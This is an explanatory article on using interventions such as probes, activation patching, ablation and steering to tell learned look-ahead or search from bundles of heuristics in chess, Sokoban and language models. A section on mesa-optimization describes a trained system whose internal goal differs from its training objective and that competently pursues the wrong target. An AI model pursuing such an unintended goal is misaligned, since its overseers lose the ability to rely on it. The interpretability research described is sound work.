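# Telling internal search from bundles of heuristics: what evidence from interventions can show

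## Search, look-ahead and heuristics inside a neural network

Chess programs have traditionally chosen their moves by search. The program examines possible moves, the replies to them, and the answers to those replies, then plays the move that leads to the best positions. A neural network, a large mathematical function whose internal settings come from training on examples, can play chess without search. It receives one position and returns a probability for every legal move. *Chessformer* (2026), a paper on chess networks, calls this "searchless" play.

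Such networks can still find moves that seem to need search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) gives a puzzle in which White's only winning move puts a knight on g6. Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then goes to h4 and delivers checkmate. A player who looked no further than the capture would think White had simply lost a knight. The network plays the knight move after a single pass through its calculations, with no outside program to try moves out.

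There are two accounts of how the network does this. In the first, it does something like what a human player does. Somewhere in its calculations it computes that the rook will give mate, and it favors the knight move for that reason. In the second, it has learned many rules about what good moves look like in the current position. Jenner and colleagues mention the knight fork, where a knight attacks two pieces at once. Forks are often good, and a network could recognize one from the geometry of the pieces without computing what happens next. In the puzzle, one rule might favor knight moves that land near the enemy king, another might favor moves that clear a line for a rook, and their combined effect could be to rank g6 highest. A *heuristic* is a learned rule of this sort, which maps features of the present situation to a preference for an output without computing consequences. A *bundle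 of heuristics* is a set of many such rules that together produce the output.

Both accounts are plausible. Human players and hand-built engines look ahead, so look-ahead works for chess. But Jenner and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that networks of this type tend to add up the results of many shallow calculations and improve their answer gradually, which is how a bundle of heuristics would operate.

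Testing the network on more puzzles will not settle whether it searches or relies on heuristics, because two models can give the same outputs for the same inputs and still compute them in very different ways (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). This network's training adds to the difficulty. Leela Chess Zero, the engine it comes from, does run a search, and Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) explain in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* that the network learns to match how often the search visited each move. If the search spent 800 of its 1,000 visits on the knight move, the training target for that move is 0.8. The targets therefore record the search's conclusions but not the lines it explored to reach them. A network could match them by learning to look ahead or by learning finer and finer rules. Wrong answers are also limited evidence, because they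 could come from gaps in a bundle of rules or from a look-ahead that reaches only a few moves deep.

### Why the mechanism matters

Much of the interest in this question comes from a worry that training can produce optimizers. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. This definition depends on internal structure, not behavior. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it runs no search; the person who designed it did the optimizing.

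Training is itself a search through possible settings of the network. If the resulting network also runs a search, Hubinger and colleagues call it a *mesa-optimizer*, and its objective may differ from the one the programmers used in training. In their example, an agent learns to reach the door in a maze, and every door in training is red. "Reach the door" and "reach something red" therefore earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may steer competently to a red object instead of the door. So a system that searches may have a goal that researchers could find by looking inside it, and it may keep pursuing that goal in situations that training never covered.

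In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Evan Hubinger argued that training might favor networks that search internally, because search is relatively simple and generalizes well. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent goal, but they acknowledge that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that. Finding search inside a network would therefore be a reason to look for a goal, but it would not show that the network has one, or that any goal it has is dangerous.

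Some researchers think a first example of mesa-optimization already exists. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) call a small network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban a "model organism" of mesa-optimization, meaning a simple case for studying it. Whether the network qualifies depends a good deal on what counts as search.

### Plans, look-ahead and search

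*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same group, distinguishes plans from search. A *plan* is a sequence of future actions. For a language model, the plan may be a word or idea that the model represents before writing it. A network can represent a plan without having compared it with alternatives.

The paper also defines a *causally represented plan* by two conditions. First, a simple model *m*, given the network's current internal state *z* and a later situation *s*, should predict with good accuracy the action *a* that the network will take in *s*. Second, if researchers change *z* so that *m* predicts a different plan, the network's later actions should follow that plan. A network that merely started to play badly after the change would not meet the second condition.

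The same paper sets stricter requirements for *search*, which must generate several possible plans, complete or partial, evaluate their predicted outcomes and select the plan with the highest value. The evaluation can be approximate and may itself rest on heuristics.

*Look-ahead* falls between holding a plan and searching. It means using information about future moves to choose the present one, and it may involve only one line of play. The chess network is looking ahead if it represents the line "knight to g6, pawn takes, rook mates" and plays the knight move because of how that line ends. To count as searching, it would also have to represent another line and reject it as worse. Jenner and colleagues draw the same boundary and claim only that the network looks ahead.

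Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, use a third standard. An agent plans, on their account, if it meets three conditions:

1. it forms plans;
2. it evaluates them by predicting their consequences;
3. those plans influence how it acts.

Older definitions in reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) usually also required an explicit world model, a component that predicts what each action will do. Bush and colleagues study agents that have no such component, so they require only that the agent predict consequences somehow.

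These standards usually give the same result, but they can differ for an agent that forms a single route, detects that a wall blocks it and repairs the blocked part. This agent meets all three conditions because it has formed a plan, evaluated it and acted on it. But it has not clearly chosen the best of several candidates, which Taufeeque and colleagues require for search. Two groups could therefore agree on every measurement of the agent and still describe it differently.

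### Three kinds of network

The evidence comes from networks that differ a lot in size and purpose but share some basic parts. A network computes in stages called *layers*, each of which takes the numbers from the previous layer and produces new ones. The numbers it computes while processing a particular input are its *activations*. In the chess network, for example, each square of the board has a list of 768 activations, which 15 layers revise in turn. Two of the three kinds of network also use *attention*, a step that lets the activations at one position draw on those at another. To complete the sentence "The Colosseum is in the city of", a language model has to use attention to bring information from the word "Colosseum" to the end of the sentence.

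**The Leela policy network.** The full Leela engine pairs a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that repeatedly explores promising lines and plays the move it has visited most. The network produces a *policy*, a list of move probabilities, and a *value*, a forecast of the game's result. Jenner and colleagues switch the search off and study the policy alone, which still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. The network is a transformer with 109 million parameters (the settings that training adjusts). It processes the 64 squares of the board much as a transformer language model processes words, and each square can draw on information from every other. The score for a move depends only on the final activations at the piece's starting and landing squares, which gives researchers a natural first guess about where information on future moves might be. Larger networks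 have followed, including the 191-million-parameter Leela-CF in *Chessformer*.

**The Sokoban agent.** In Sokoban, a player walks around a grid of floor and walls and pushes boxes onto targets. Both research groups use a version with an eight-by-eight playable area, four boxes and four targets. Walking into a box pushes it one square, provided that square holds neither a wall nor another box. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there for good, and a push that looks like progress can make the level impossible several moves later. The agent earns one point for each box it pushes onto a target and ten for finishing the level. It loses one point for each box it pushes off a target and a small amount for every step.

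The agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a design that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It is *recurrent*, meaning that it carries a memory from one move to the next. This memory has the same layout as the board, with 32 activations for each square in each layer. The agents discussed here have three layers and run through them three times before every move, which gives nine layers of computation in sequence. Training was *model-free*, so the agent had no built-in model of what its moves would do and learned from reward alone. Its play looks planned, and Bush and colleagues ask whether it is or whether complex learned heuristics only make it look that way. Bush's and Taufeeque's teams trained separate agents of this design, so a finding about one may not hold in every detail for the other.

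**Language models.** A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Each run of the model yields one new token. To write a sentence, the model adds that token to the text and runs again, and as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, observe, a chat window hides all this behind one block of finished text. Attention here reaches back to earlier tokens and never forward to later ones. There is also no board, hence no obvious square on which to look for a future move. A plan might be the rhyme word for the end of a line, present in the activations while the model is still writing the line's first words. (Models can also write out several options and compare them on the page. That is search in plain view, and anyone can read it. The harder question is what happens inside the runs, before any word appears.)

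### Reading activations and editing them

A *probe* is a simple model that researchers train to read a given piece of information from activations. Bush and colleagues use probes on the Sokoban agent to predict, for each square, whether the agent will later push a box off it, and in which direction. The five possible answers are up, down, left, right and never. For each answer, the probe multiplies the square's 32 activations by 32 learned weights and adds up the products, then picks the answer with the highest total. With only 160 weights in all, the probe can hardly be solving the level by itself.

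Suppose the probe does well. The information is then present in the activations, but the network may still make no use of it. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, construct a tiny network in which this is easy to see. It takes three numbers, *i*, *j* and *k*, and its output is their sum. Its middle stage computes three quantities side by side:

- *i* + *j*
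- *i* + *j* + *k*
- *k*

The last stage multiplies these by 0, 1 and 0 and adds the results. A probe on the first quantity will recover *i* + *j* perfectly, but changing that quantity to any other number would leave the output the same, because the network multiplies it by zero. A future chess move could likewise be present in the activations as a by-product of some other calculation. A probe can reveal a correlation between activations and a property but cannot show whether the property plays any part in the network's predictions, which Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, treats as a main limitation of the method.

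To find that out, researchers have to change the activations and see what happens. They have three common ways of doing so.

*Activation patching* overwrites some activations with those from a run on a different input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists several other names for it, including causal tracing and interchange intervention. In the example from Lincroft and colleagues, a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", then "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". On a third run, it gets the Colosseum sentence again, but with the activations at one layer and one position copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves toward "Paris", those activations were enough to cause the shift. If it stays at "Rome", the information that distinguishes the two sentences lies somewhere else.

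Patching also works in the opposite direction. Jenner and colleagues run the network on an intact puzzle and replace some of its activations with those from a slightly altered position, such as one with a piece added or removed. If the network then assigns a lower probability to the right move, it depended on something in the activations that were replaced. The two directions test different things, because information can be enough to produce an answer without being necessary for it.

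*Ablation* removes a component's contribution, for example by setting it to zero. But the component may never take the value zero in normal operation, so the network may fail for reasons unrelated to the information it lost. In their 2025 work on Sokoban, Taufeeque and colleagues reduce this risk by zeroing the earlier contents of one part of the agent's memory and letting the network recompute that part from the observation. This erases whatever the part was storing over several moves, such as a stretch of a route, while keeping its activations closer to those the network encountered in training.

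*Steering* adds a vector (a list of numbers) to a network's activations to push the network toward a given representation. The vector can be a probe's weights. To make the Sokoban agent represent that a box will move right from a certain square, Bush and colleagues add the probe's 32 weights for "right" to the 32 activations at that square. If the agent uses this representation as part of a plan, it should then push the box right.

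How much to add is a delicate matter. Too little has no effect and too much can scramble the agent's behavior. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore look for the smallest change that lifts the probe's reading to a chosen level α. With *h* for the activations and *p* for the probe's weights, the reading is the product *h*·*p*, and the edited activations are

*h*′ = *h* + *p* × max(0, α − *h*·*p*) / ‖*p*‖²

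where ‖*p*‖² is the sum of the squared weights. If the reading is already at α or above, the formula adds nothing. Otherwise it adds just enough to bring the reading up to α exactly.

All three methods give causal evidence, which a probe alone cannot. But Barez and colleagues warn that showing an intervention can alter a behavior is a much weaker claim than identifying the mechanism behind it. In a chess network, for example, a large enough disturbance almost anywhere will change the move it plays. Evidence for an internal search must also show that the behavior matches the edited plan, that the effect is specific to the edit, that the network compares its plan with alternatives, and that the result holds under new kinds of edits.

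## What each hypothesis predicts when a plan is edited

Researchers have no agreed test for an internal search. Various papers do set requirements that such a test could draw on, and four of these bear directly on edits to a plan:

- *Counterfactual match.* The network does what the edited plan says, and not merely something different from before.
- *Specificity.* The edit changes what the plan hypothesis says it should and leaves the rest alone, while control edits of equal size do not have this effect.
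- *Comparison with alternatives.* Changing what an unchosen plan is worth can change the choice.
- *Generalization.* The hypothesis still predicts correctly under kinds of edits that nobody used when looking for the representation.

None of the papers requires all four, and a researcher could reasonably add others. An edit is also useful only if the rival explanations predict different results, so it helps to start with a case small enough to calculate what each one predicts.

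### Two routes to one goal

An agent stands at a fork in a maze. Reaching the goal earns 10 points, and each step subtracts 1. The left route takes 3 steps, so it is worth 10 − 3 = 7. The right route takes 5 steps and is worth 5. The agent goes left.

Suppose researchers can find three things in an agent's activations and edit each one separately, without changing the maze: the length of each route, whether each square along it is open or blocked, and the current plan, which is either "left" or "right". If they edit the activations to represent an open square as blocked, the agent will be acting on a mistake. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use three conditions for saying that part of a system represents a property: it must carry information about the property, the system must use that information, and it must be possible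 for the representation to be wrong. If the agent avoids the open square because its activations mark it as blocked, those activations meet the last two conditions.

At least three kinds of mechanism could be behind the move to the left.

A *searcher* calculates the value of both routes before every step, from their lengths and which squares are open. A route with a blocked square gets a value of 0 because it can't be completed. The searcher then stores the better route as its plan and takes the plan's first step.

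A *plan executor* takes the next step of whatever plan is stored, without checking the plan against the map. Some earlier process, perhaps a rule for choosing the nearer goal, put "left" in the plan.

*Additive rules* give each direction 10 votes for leading to a goal, subtract 1 for each step of the route, and subtract a fixed penalty if the route has a blocked square. The direction with more votes wins. The votes closely resemble the searcher's values, as one would expect if training favors rules that give good answers. But the rules never compute whether a route actually reaches its goal. A blocked square only subtracts votes, and training determines how many. The predictions below use a light penalty of ½ vote and a heavy penalty of 4. Neither version uses the stored plan, even though a probe might be able to read one.

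These predictions depend on the assumptions above. A searcher that chose its route once at the start and then followed it would behave like a plan executor from then on. A set of rules would also behave like a plan executor if one strong rule favored the stored direction.

### Swapping values between runs

Researchers can get predictions from a hypothesis by writing it as an algorithm. They can then check whether edits to the network have the same effects as the corresponding edits to the algorithm. If they do, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network, which means it leaves out most of the detail but gets the causes and effects right. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* explains the method with a network that adds three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*.

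The researchers begin with a candidate algorithm, which here adds *x* and *y* and then adds *z* to the result. They map its variables to the network. Perhaps a certain group of activations holds *x* + *y*, though they may have to try many groups to find one that does. They then carry out an *interchange intervention*, which is activation patching where the algorithm predicts the result. They run the network on (4, 5, 6) and save the activations in the chosen group. They run it again on (1, 2, 3), but replace that group's activations with the saved ones. If the group holds *x* + *y*, the network now has a 9 where it would have had a 3, and it should answer 9 + 3 = 12. An answer of 6 would suggest that the network does not use these activations, and an answer of 15 would suggest that the activations also carried over the third number.

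Written generally, the hypothesis passes on a pair of inputs *a* and *b* if

*A*(*a*; *V* ← *b*) = *N*(*a*; *H* ← *b*)

The left side is the algorithm's output on *a* when its variable *V* is set to the value it has on *b*. The right side is the network's output on *a* when the activations *H* are replaced with those from its run on *b*. In real networks, the two sides seldom match for every pair of inputs, so researchers often report the share of pairs for which they match, called the *interchange intervention accuracy*. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a later theoretical paper, treats this as one of several measures of how faithful an explanation is, and lets the choice of interventions depend on the purpose.

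That choice can greatly change the score. Suppose the candidate algorithm is the searcher and the variable is the value of the right route. If researchers copy this value from a maze where the right route takes 4 steps, it rises from 5 to 6, still below the left route's 7, so the algorithm still outputs "left". A network that didn't use the edited activations would also go left, and would pass. If 80 of 100 swaps were of this kind, such a network would score 80%. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* therefore singles out *impactful* pairs, in which the swap should change the answer. Copying the value from a maze where the right route takes 2 steps would be impactful, because it would raise the right route's value to 8.

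The same paper gives an example of partial success. It tests two language networks on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A network based on BERT, an early transformer language model, gets 88% right, and an older recurrent design gets 46%. The candidate algorithm compares matching phrases in the two sentences and combines the results step by step. The researchers used 1,000 examples, which give a million ordered pairs to swap between. They looked for the largest set of examples in which every swap came out as the algorithm predicted and at least one swap was impactful. For almost every step of the algorithm, they found a set of significant size in the BERT network, but the sets in the recurrent network were much smaller. Probes found information about one of the phrase comparisons at nearly every location, while swaps identified only a few locations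 where the network used it.

A high match rate for one algorithm is still weak evidence if a rival would match just as often. Additive rules also compute a total for the right route, and copying in a higher total would send them right too. To separate the rules from the searcher, researchers have to go one stage further back, to the length and the blocked square, and see how the network combines them. (A match rate can mislead in other ways as well: *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) finds that two edits can match equally often and yet differ in how much of their effect the network itself would produce.)

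### What the rivals do under five edits

The table gives each mechanism's first move. The numbers in brackets are the scores for left and right, in that order.

| Edit to the activations | Searcher | Plan executor | Rules, light penalty | Rules, heavy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | Left (7, 5) | Left | Left (7, 5) | Left (7, 5) |
| Block a later square on the left route | Right (0, 5) | Left | Left (6½, 5) | Right (3, 5) |
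| Shorten the right route to 2 steps | Right (7, 8) | Left | Right (7, 8) | Right (7, 8) |
| Shorten the right route to 2 steps and block its last square | Left (7, 0) | Left | Right (7, 7½) | Left (7, 4) |
| Write "right" into the plan | Left (7, 5) | Right | Left (7, 5) | Left (7, 5) |
| Make an irrelevant edit of equal size | Left (7, 5) | Left | Left (7, 5) | Left (7, 5) |

The plan executor is easy to tell from the searcher because it does not respond to changes in the routes. Rules with a light penalty are also easy to detect, because they go left into a blocked route and go right when a short route has a blocked end.

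Rules with a heavy penalty choose the same move as the searcher in every row, but they compute it differently. Under the rules, shortening the right route adds 3 votes to its total whether the route is open (5 to 8) or blocked (1 to 4). For the searcher, shortening adds 3 to an open route and nothing to a blocked one. Researchers can't see this difference in the agent's choice, because left wins in both blocked cases. They might see it in the network's scores for the two moves, provided they read the scores before the network converts them into probabilities. That conversion can make additive effects look as if they interact.

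*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) centers on choosing edits for which the candidates predict different results. Its procedure starts with models that all fit the observations, carries out an intervention on which some of them disagree, and drops those that predicted the wrong result. It repeats this until no permitted intervention can separate the remaining models. Suppose the agent in the maze is a searcher. Shortening the right route would eliminate the plan executor, and blocking the left route would eliminate the light-penalty rules. The heavy-penalty rules would remain alongside the searcher, because no other edit in the table would eliminate them.

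Every surviving hypothesis is guaranteed to predict the true mechanism's response to all the permitted edits only if that mechanism was on the original list. In that case, it doesn't matter for those edits which survivor is correct. In one test, Khanzadeh and colleagues used networks that bypassed a unit all the candidate explanations relied on. The procedure could still issue certificates of agreement covering interventions on that unit, and twenty random checks refuted 69% of them. A research team that considers only "search" and "simple rules" runs the same risk if the network does something else.

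### What the criteria rule out

The second condition in Taufeeque and colleagues' definition of a causally represented plan requires counterfactual match. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives the general reason, which is that having a particular causal structure means satisfying certain statements about what would happen under interventions. An agent that froze at the fork after researchers wrote "right" into its plan would fail. A plan executor would pass easily because all it does is follow the stored plan, and so would a single rule that votes for the stored direction.

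**Specificity** comes from how researchers run their experiments, not from the definitions of plans and search in these papers. Bush and colleagues, for example, repeated their edits with vectors from randomly initialized probes, scaled to about the same size as the trained ones. If the random vectors had redirected the agent just as often, there would have been no reason to think the trained vectors carried a plan.

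*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) shows how an experiment can mislead without such a control. It studies robot-control models that store a memory during a first attempt at a task and use it in a second. Swapping the memory changed whether the second attempt succeeded in about 14% of cases, but a matched control edit did almost as much. The difference was about 1 percentage point, with a 95% interval from −3.1 to +5.2. Even a change of one unit in the last place, the smallest possible change to a stored number, altered 46 of 388 outcomes, while an exact rerun altered none. The system was so sensitive that almost any disturbance could turn a success into a failure, so the changed outcomes do not show that the models used the memory's content.

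The irrelevant edit serves the same purpose in the maze. All four mechanisms predict that it will have no effect, so it can't distinguish between them, but it can reveal that the network is merely fragile. Heuristics can easily meet this criterion. They may even look more specific than a search, because editing one feature may change only one vote, whereas blocking one square can change the value of every route through it. Researchers therefore have to use the hypothesis to define "the rest" before they look at the results.

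Taufeeque and colleagues' definition of search requires comparison with alternatives. Their 2025 paper on Sokoban also lists four components that a search algorithm needs: a representation of states, a model of which states each action leads to, a heuristic that decides what to explore next, and a value function that chooses between plans when exploration ends. The value function varies a good deal between algorithms. A\*, a standard route-finding algorithm, uses the actual length of the completed path, while the chess engine Stockfish applies a learned evaluation to the positions at the ends of its lines.

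Shortening the right route tests the value function directly, because it improves an alternative while leaving the current plan intact. If the agent still went left, that would be evidence against search, provided other edits had shown that it uses route lengths. Blocking the left route is a weaker test, because an agent could detect the block, drop its plan and take the only other route without comparing any values. Like an agent that repairs a single blocked route, it would be planning by Bush and colleagues' standard, but it would not clearly be searching.

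Two kinds of heuristic account could still pass. Additive rules respond to a shorter right route because each direction gets its own votes. The other possibility is a race, in which the network extends both routes one square at a time and the first to reach the goal suppresses the other. Shorter routes usually finish first, so a race gives the right answer in the maze without computing 7 or 8. Taufeeque and colleagues found something close to this in their agent. When they edited its memory so that a 13-step path and a 7-step path each had two squares left to complete, the agent took the 13-step path.

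The case for generalization as a criterion comes from work on what makes an explanation good. Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss a theorem by Sutter and colleagues which implies that, under mild assumptions and with no limit on how variables map to activations, every network implements every algorithm. With a sufficiently contrived map, almost any network would therefore count as implementing search. Geiger and colleagues accept such maps as implementations in a minimal sense, but argue that a good explanation should also predict what a system will do in new circumstances. They imagine a child who is shown a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and can say whether both pairs show the same relation (same or different). If the child judges sameness in general, it should also succeed when arrows replace the faces, as long as it can tell up from down. If it fails, "the child judges sameness in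 general" was too broad an explanation.

Observations alone cannot settle this, however many there are. Khanzadeh and colleagues trained image classifiers on 60,000 pictures of colored digits in which the ink's hue tracked the size of the digit. The classifiers made no errors on new pictures of the same kind. But when the researchers edited single digits, the classifiers disagreed with shape-based labels 26% of the time, as often as hue-based labels would have.

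New edits can also distinguish the searcher from the heavy-penalty rules. Suppose researchers lengthen the left route to 9 steps, shorten the right route to 2, and block the right route's last square. The searcher goes left, by 1 to 0, while the rules go right, by 4 votes to 1. A defender of the heuristic account could reply that the penalty is actually 10, which would make the rules go left again. If the penalty is large enough, the rules agree with the searcher whenever exactly one route is open and that route is worth taking. Rules with such a penalty compute something close to the value of each route, so part of the disagreement is about whether to call that computation search or heuristics.

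Researchers could learn more by editing the agent's activations so that one square on the left costs 4 points instead of 1. The left route would then be worth 4, and a searcher that added up the costs would go right. A race would still go left, as would rules that only count steps, because the left route is the same length as before. This test needs an agent that represents the cost of individual squares, which would be of little use to a Sokoban agent because every step in the game costs the same.

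### When the agent obeys a bad plan

In the maze, writing "right" into the plan replaces a route worth 7 with one worth 5. If the agent goes right, the edit passes the test of counterfactual match, which is good evidence that the plan is causal. It is also evidence that the agent didn't evaluate the plan, because a searcher that still had correct information about both routes should have noticed that left was better. If the agent goes left, it may have evaluated the plan and rejected it, or it may never have used the plan at all.

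The Sokoban agent that Taufeeque and colleagues studied in 2024 tended to resist edits that would have made it push a box into an obvious dead end. This lowered its score for causal effect, even though a good planner would also resist such edits. In most cases, the agent also returned to a better plan once the researchers stopped editing. They point out that this return could be a malfunction, because they had edited only one square and the others still held contradictory information.

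A searcher may follow an edited plan if the edit also changes what it evaluates. If researchers write "right" into the plan and also mark a square on the left as blocked, the searcher's evaluation can favor going right too, so going right is no longer evidence against evaluation. Bush and colleagues similarly write in the start of a longer route and mark the squares of the shorter one as never used. Combining the edits makes the result less informative. In the example, the plan executor would also go right because of the stored plan, and the heavy-penalty rules would go right because of the blocked square.

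Researchers who want to know whether the agent will correct a bad plan also have to give it the chance before it moves. Suppose they force it to take one step to the right and then stop editing. The goal is now 4 steps away whether the agent carries on or turns back (1 step to the fork and 3 along the left route). Both options are worth 6, so even a perfect searcher has no reason to return. After a second forced step, carrying on is strictly better.

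In a cleaner experiment, researchers would write the same bad plan into the network at two different moments, once before it evaluates its routes and once after. The searcher would overwrite the early edit and go left, but it would follow the late one and go right. A plan executor would go right both times, and rules that don't use the plan would go left both times. Researchers wouldn't need to know in advance where the evaluation happens, because they could try the edit at each layer and look for one where the network starts to follow it. But a network that used heavy-penalty rules to write its plan and then followed that plan would respond to both edits exactly as the searcher does. The experiment can therefore show that a network recomputes its plan and then acts on it, but researchers would still have to change the value of one of the routes to find out whether the network compares them.

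## What a bundle of heuristics looks like under intervention

The additive rules in the maze are imaginary, so a defender of the heuristic account can adjust the rules' penalties after every failed test. The account is more useful when it makes predictions of its own, as it does for some networks researchers have studied. The two best-known cases are arithmetic in language models and a network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Neither task requires planning, so these cases can't show how a chess network picks its moves, but they do show how a network responds to edits when heuristics describe it well.

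### Arithmetic from number patterns

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models answer problems such as "226 − 68 =". Most of their results are for Llama3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. They looked at individual *neurons*. A neuron is a single activation that controls how strongly the network adds a fixed vector to its running calculation, and that vector raises the scores of some outputs and lowers the scores of others. In the second half of the network, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5% of them) were enough to produce the right answers when the researchers held the layer's other neurons at their average values.

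Many of these neurons respond to patterns that a person can recognize. One is active for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and its vector raises the scores of numbers in that range. The researchers drew up five types of heuristic from examples like this:

- a number lies in a certain range;
- a number leaves a certain remainder, as even numbers do when divided by 2;
- a number's digits fit a template, such as 1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units place;
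- the two numbers in the problem are equal;
- in division, the answer belongs to a small set such as 4, 5 and 7.

To classify a neuron, the researchers counted the problems that fit a given heuristic, say 500, and took the 500 problems that activated the neuron most. If the two lists overlapped by at least 60%, they gave the neuron that heuristic's label. For heuristics about the answer, they also considered how far the neuron's vector favored the right number. This procedure labeled 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation. The experiments in which they removed neurons are better evidence, because the list of possible ranges, remainders and templates is long, which makes a match easier to find.

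In the first experiment, Nikankin and colleagues set every neuron of one heuristic type to zero, then tested the model on 100 problems that fit the heuristic and 100 that did not, all of which it had previously answered correctly. Accuracy on the matching problems fell by 29 points on average, out of 95%, and for most heuristics it fell less on the non-matching problems. The damage was therefore selective but far from complete. They say it was incomplete because neurons don't always fire when their pattern is present and because several heuristics support each answer at once.

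In the second experiment, the researchers picked a problem, such as "226 − 68", and removed neurons whose heuristics fit its numbers or its answer. This lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons whose heuristics did not fit, so the drop didn't come simply from losing that many neurons. In one of the smaller models, Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined. But the experiment can't show that the neurons work independently of each other, because a step-by-step procedure with specialized parts would also break if it lost the parts a problem needs.

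### How the arithmetic result has held up

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) found that three Llama models each use a common set of heuristic neurons for problems written in symbols, words and Python code. Removing this set ruined performance, while removing a random set of the same size had little effect. They also took problems that a model solved in one format but failed in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run to the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. However, these neurons help to write the answer, so the copied activations may simply have carried it over from the successful run. On average, only 30.6% of the shared neurons had exactly the same heuristic labels in all three formats, although the labels overlapped well above chance.

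Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, tested a bundle's predictions more directly. They asked models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. In base-10 logarithms, the numbers favor 110 cm by 1.96 and the units favor 1.2 m by 2, so 1.2 m wins by a margin of 0.04. For metric lengths in Qwen3-4B-Base, the correct margin explained 69% of the variation in how strongly the model preferred one answer to the other. A cruder formula, based only on which number was larger and which unit was larger, explained 82%. On close comparisons, the correct margin explained 2% and the crude formula 76%. Edits to the activations that represent the number and unit differences also shifted the answers more effectively than edits based on rival explanations.

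The correct rule here also adds the difference between the numbers to the difference between the units, so additive effects alone don't show that the model uses a heuristic. The evidence for a heuristic is that the model's preferences follow the crude cues even where those cues give the wrong answer.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) see more order in arithmetic than the phrase "bag of heuristics" suggests. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, they examined largely the same models and concluded that a model represents a number as a position on a line and on several dials, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100, and adds by turning the dials. A neuron that fires for answers ending in 8 can therefore be described either as a digit-template heuristic or as a reading from the 10-dial. When the researchers replaced important neurons' inputs with values from fitted wave-like formulas,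 the model kept roughly 75% of the performance it had with the real values. But they couldn't isolate the step that combines two numbers' dials into their sum, and they acknowledge that the model may use other methods too.

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds. They ran a model on 347 + 231 = 578 but replaced the units group's activations with those from 261 + 512 = 773. This should change only the last digit, giving 573. In Llama 3 8B, such edits produced exactly the intended answer in 51% of additions for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. They also copied units activations from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 carries a 1. The answers shifted mostly toward 572, not 582, so the units group apparently holds the digit without the carry. In a small follow-up, they found a neuron for even answers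 in the units group and one for answers from 900 to 999 in the hundreds group. Heuristic neurons could therefore be parts of a digit-by-digit procedure, and Baeumel and colleagues conclude that a model can fit both descriptions.

### Othello as a list of patterns

In Othello, a player must place a disc so that a straight line of the opponent's discs lies between it and another of the player's own discs. The discs in between then change color. Othello-GPT is a transformer with 25 million parameters that takes a list of moves and predicts which moves are legal next. Its input doesn't include the board, but probes can recover the state of each square from its activations. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (jylin04, JackS and colleagues, 2024), an interim report on the forum LessWrong, examines how the network computes the board state and then the legal moves.

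For the board, the report describes a rule that fires when a player moves to A4 and B4 and C4 are occupied, and marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. Sometimes B4 or C4 is not the opponent's, and later layers have to correct the mistake. For legal moves, the researchers list 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal. In three of the layers, neurons that each serve a single move detected 75% of these patterns almost perfectly.

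They then removed such neurons one at a time, in positions containing the neuron's pattern. In layers 3 to 6, the probability of the move in question fell by 1.5% on average, while other squares changed by 0.03%. The 0.03% figure is weaker evidence of specificity than it looks, because probabilities must sum to 1. If these are percentage points, a loss of 1.5 on one square raises each of about 60 other outputs by about 0.025 on average, and larger rises and falls could cancel out within that average. In the final layer, removal raised the move's probability by 15%, so the neurons there lower the probability of legal moves, possibly because the network trained on random legal moves and has to give them all similar probabilities.

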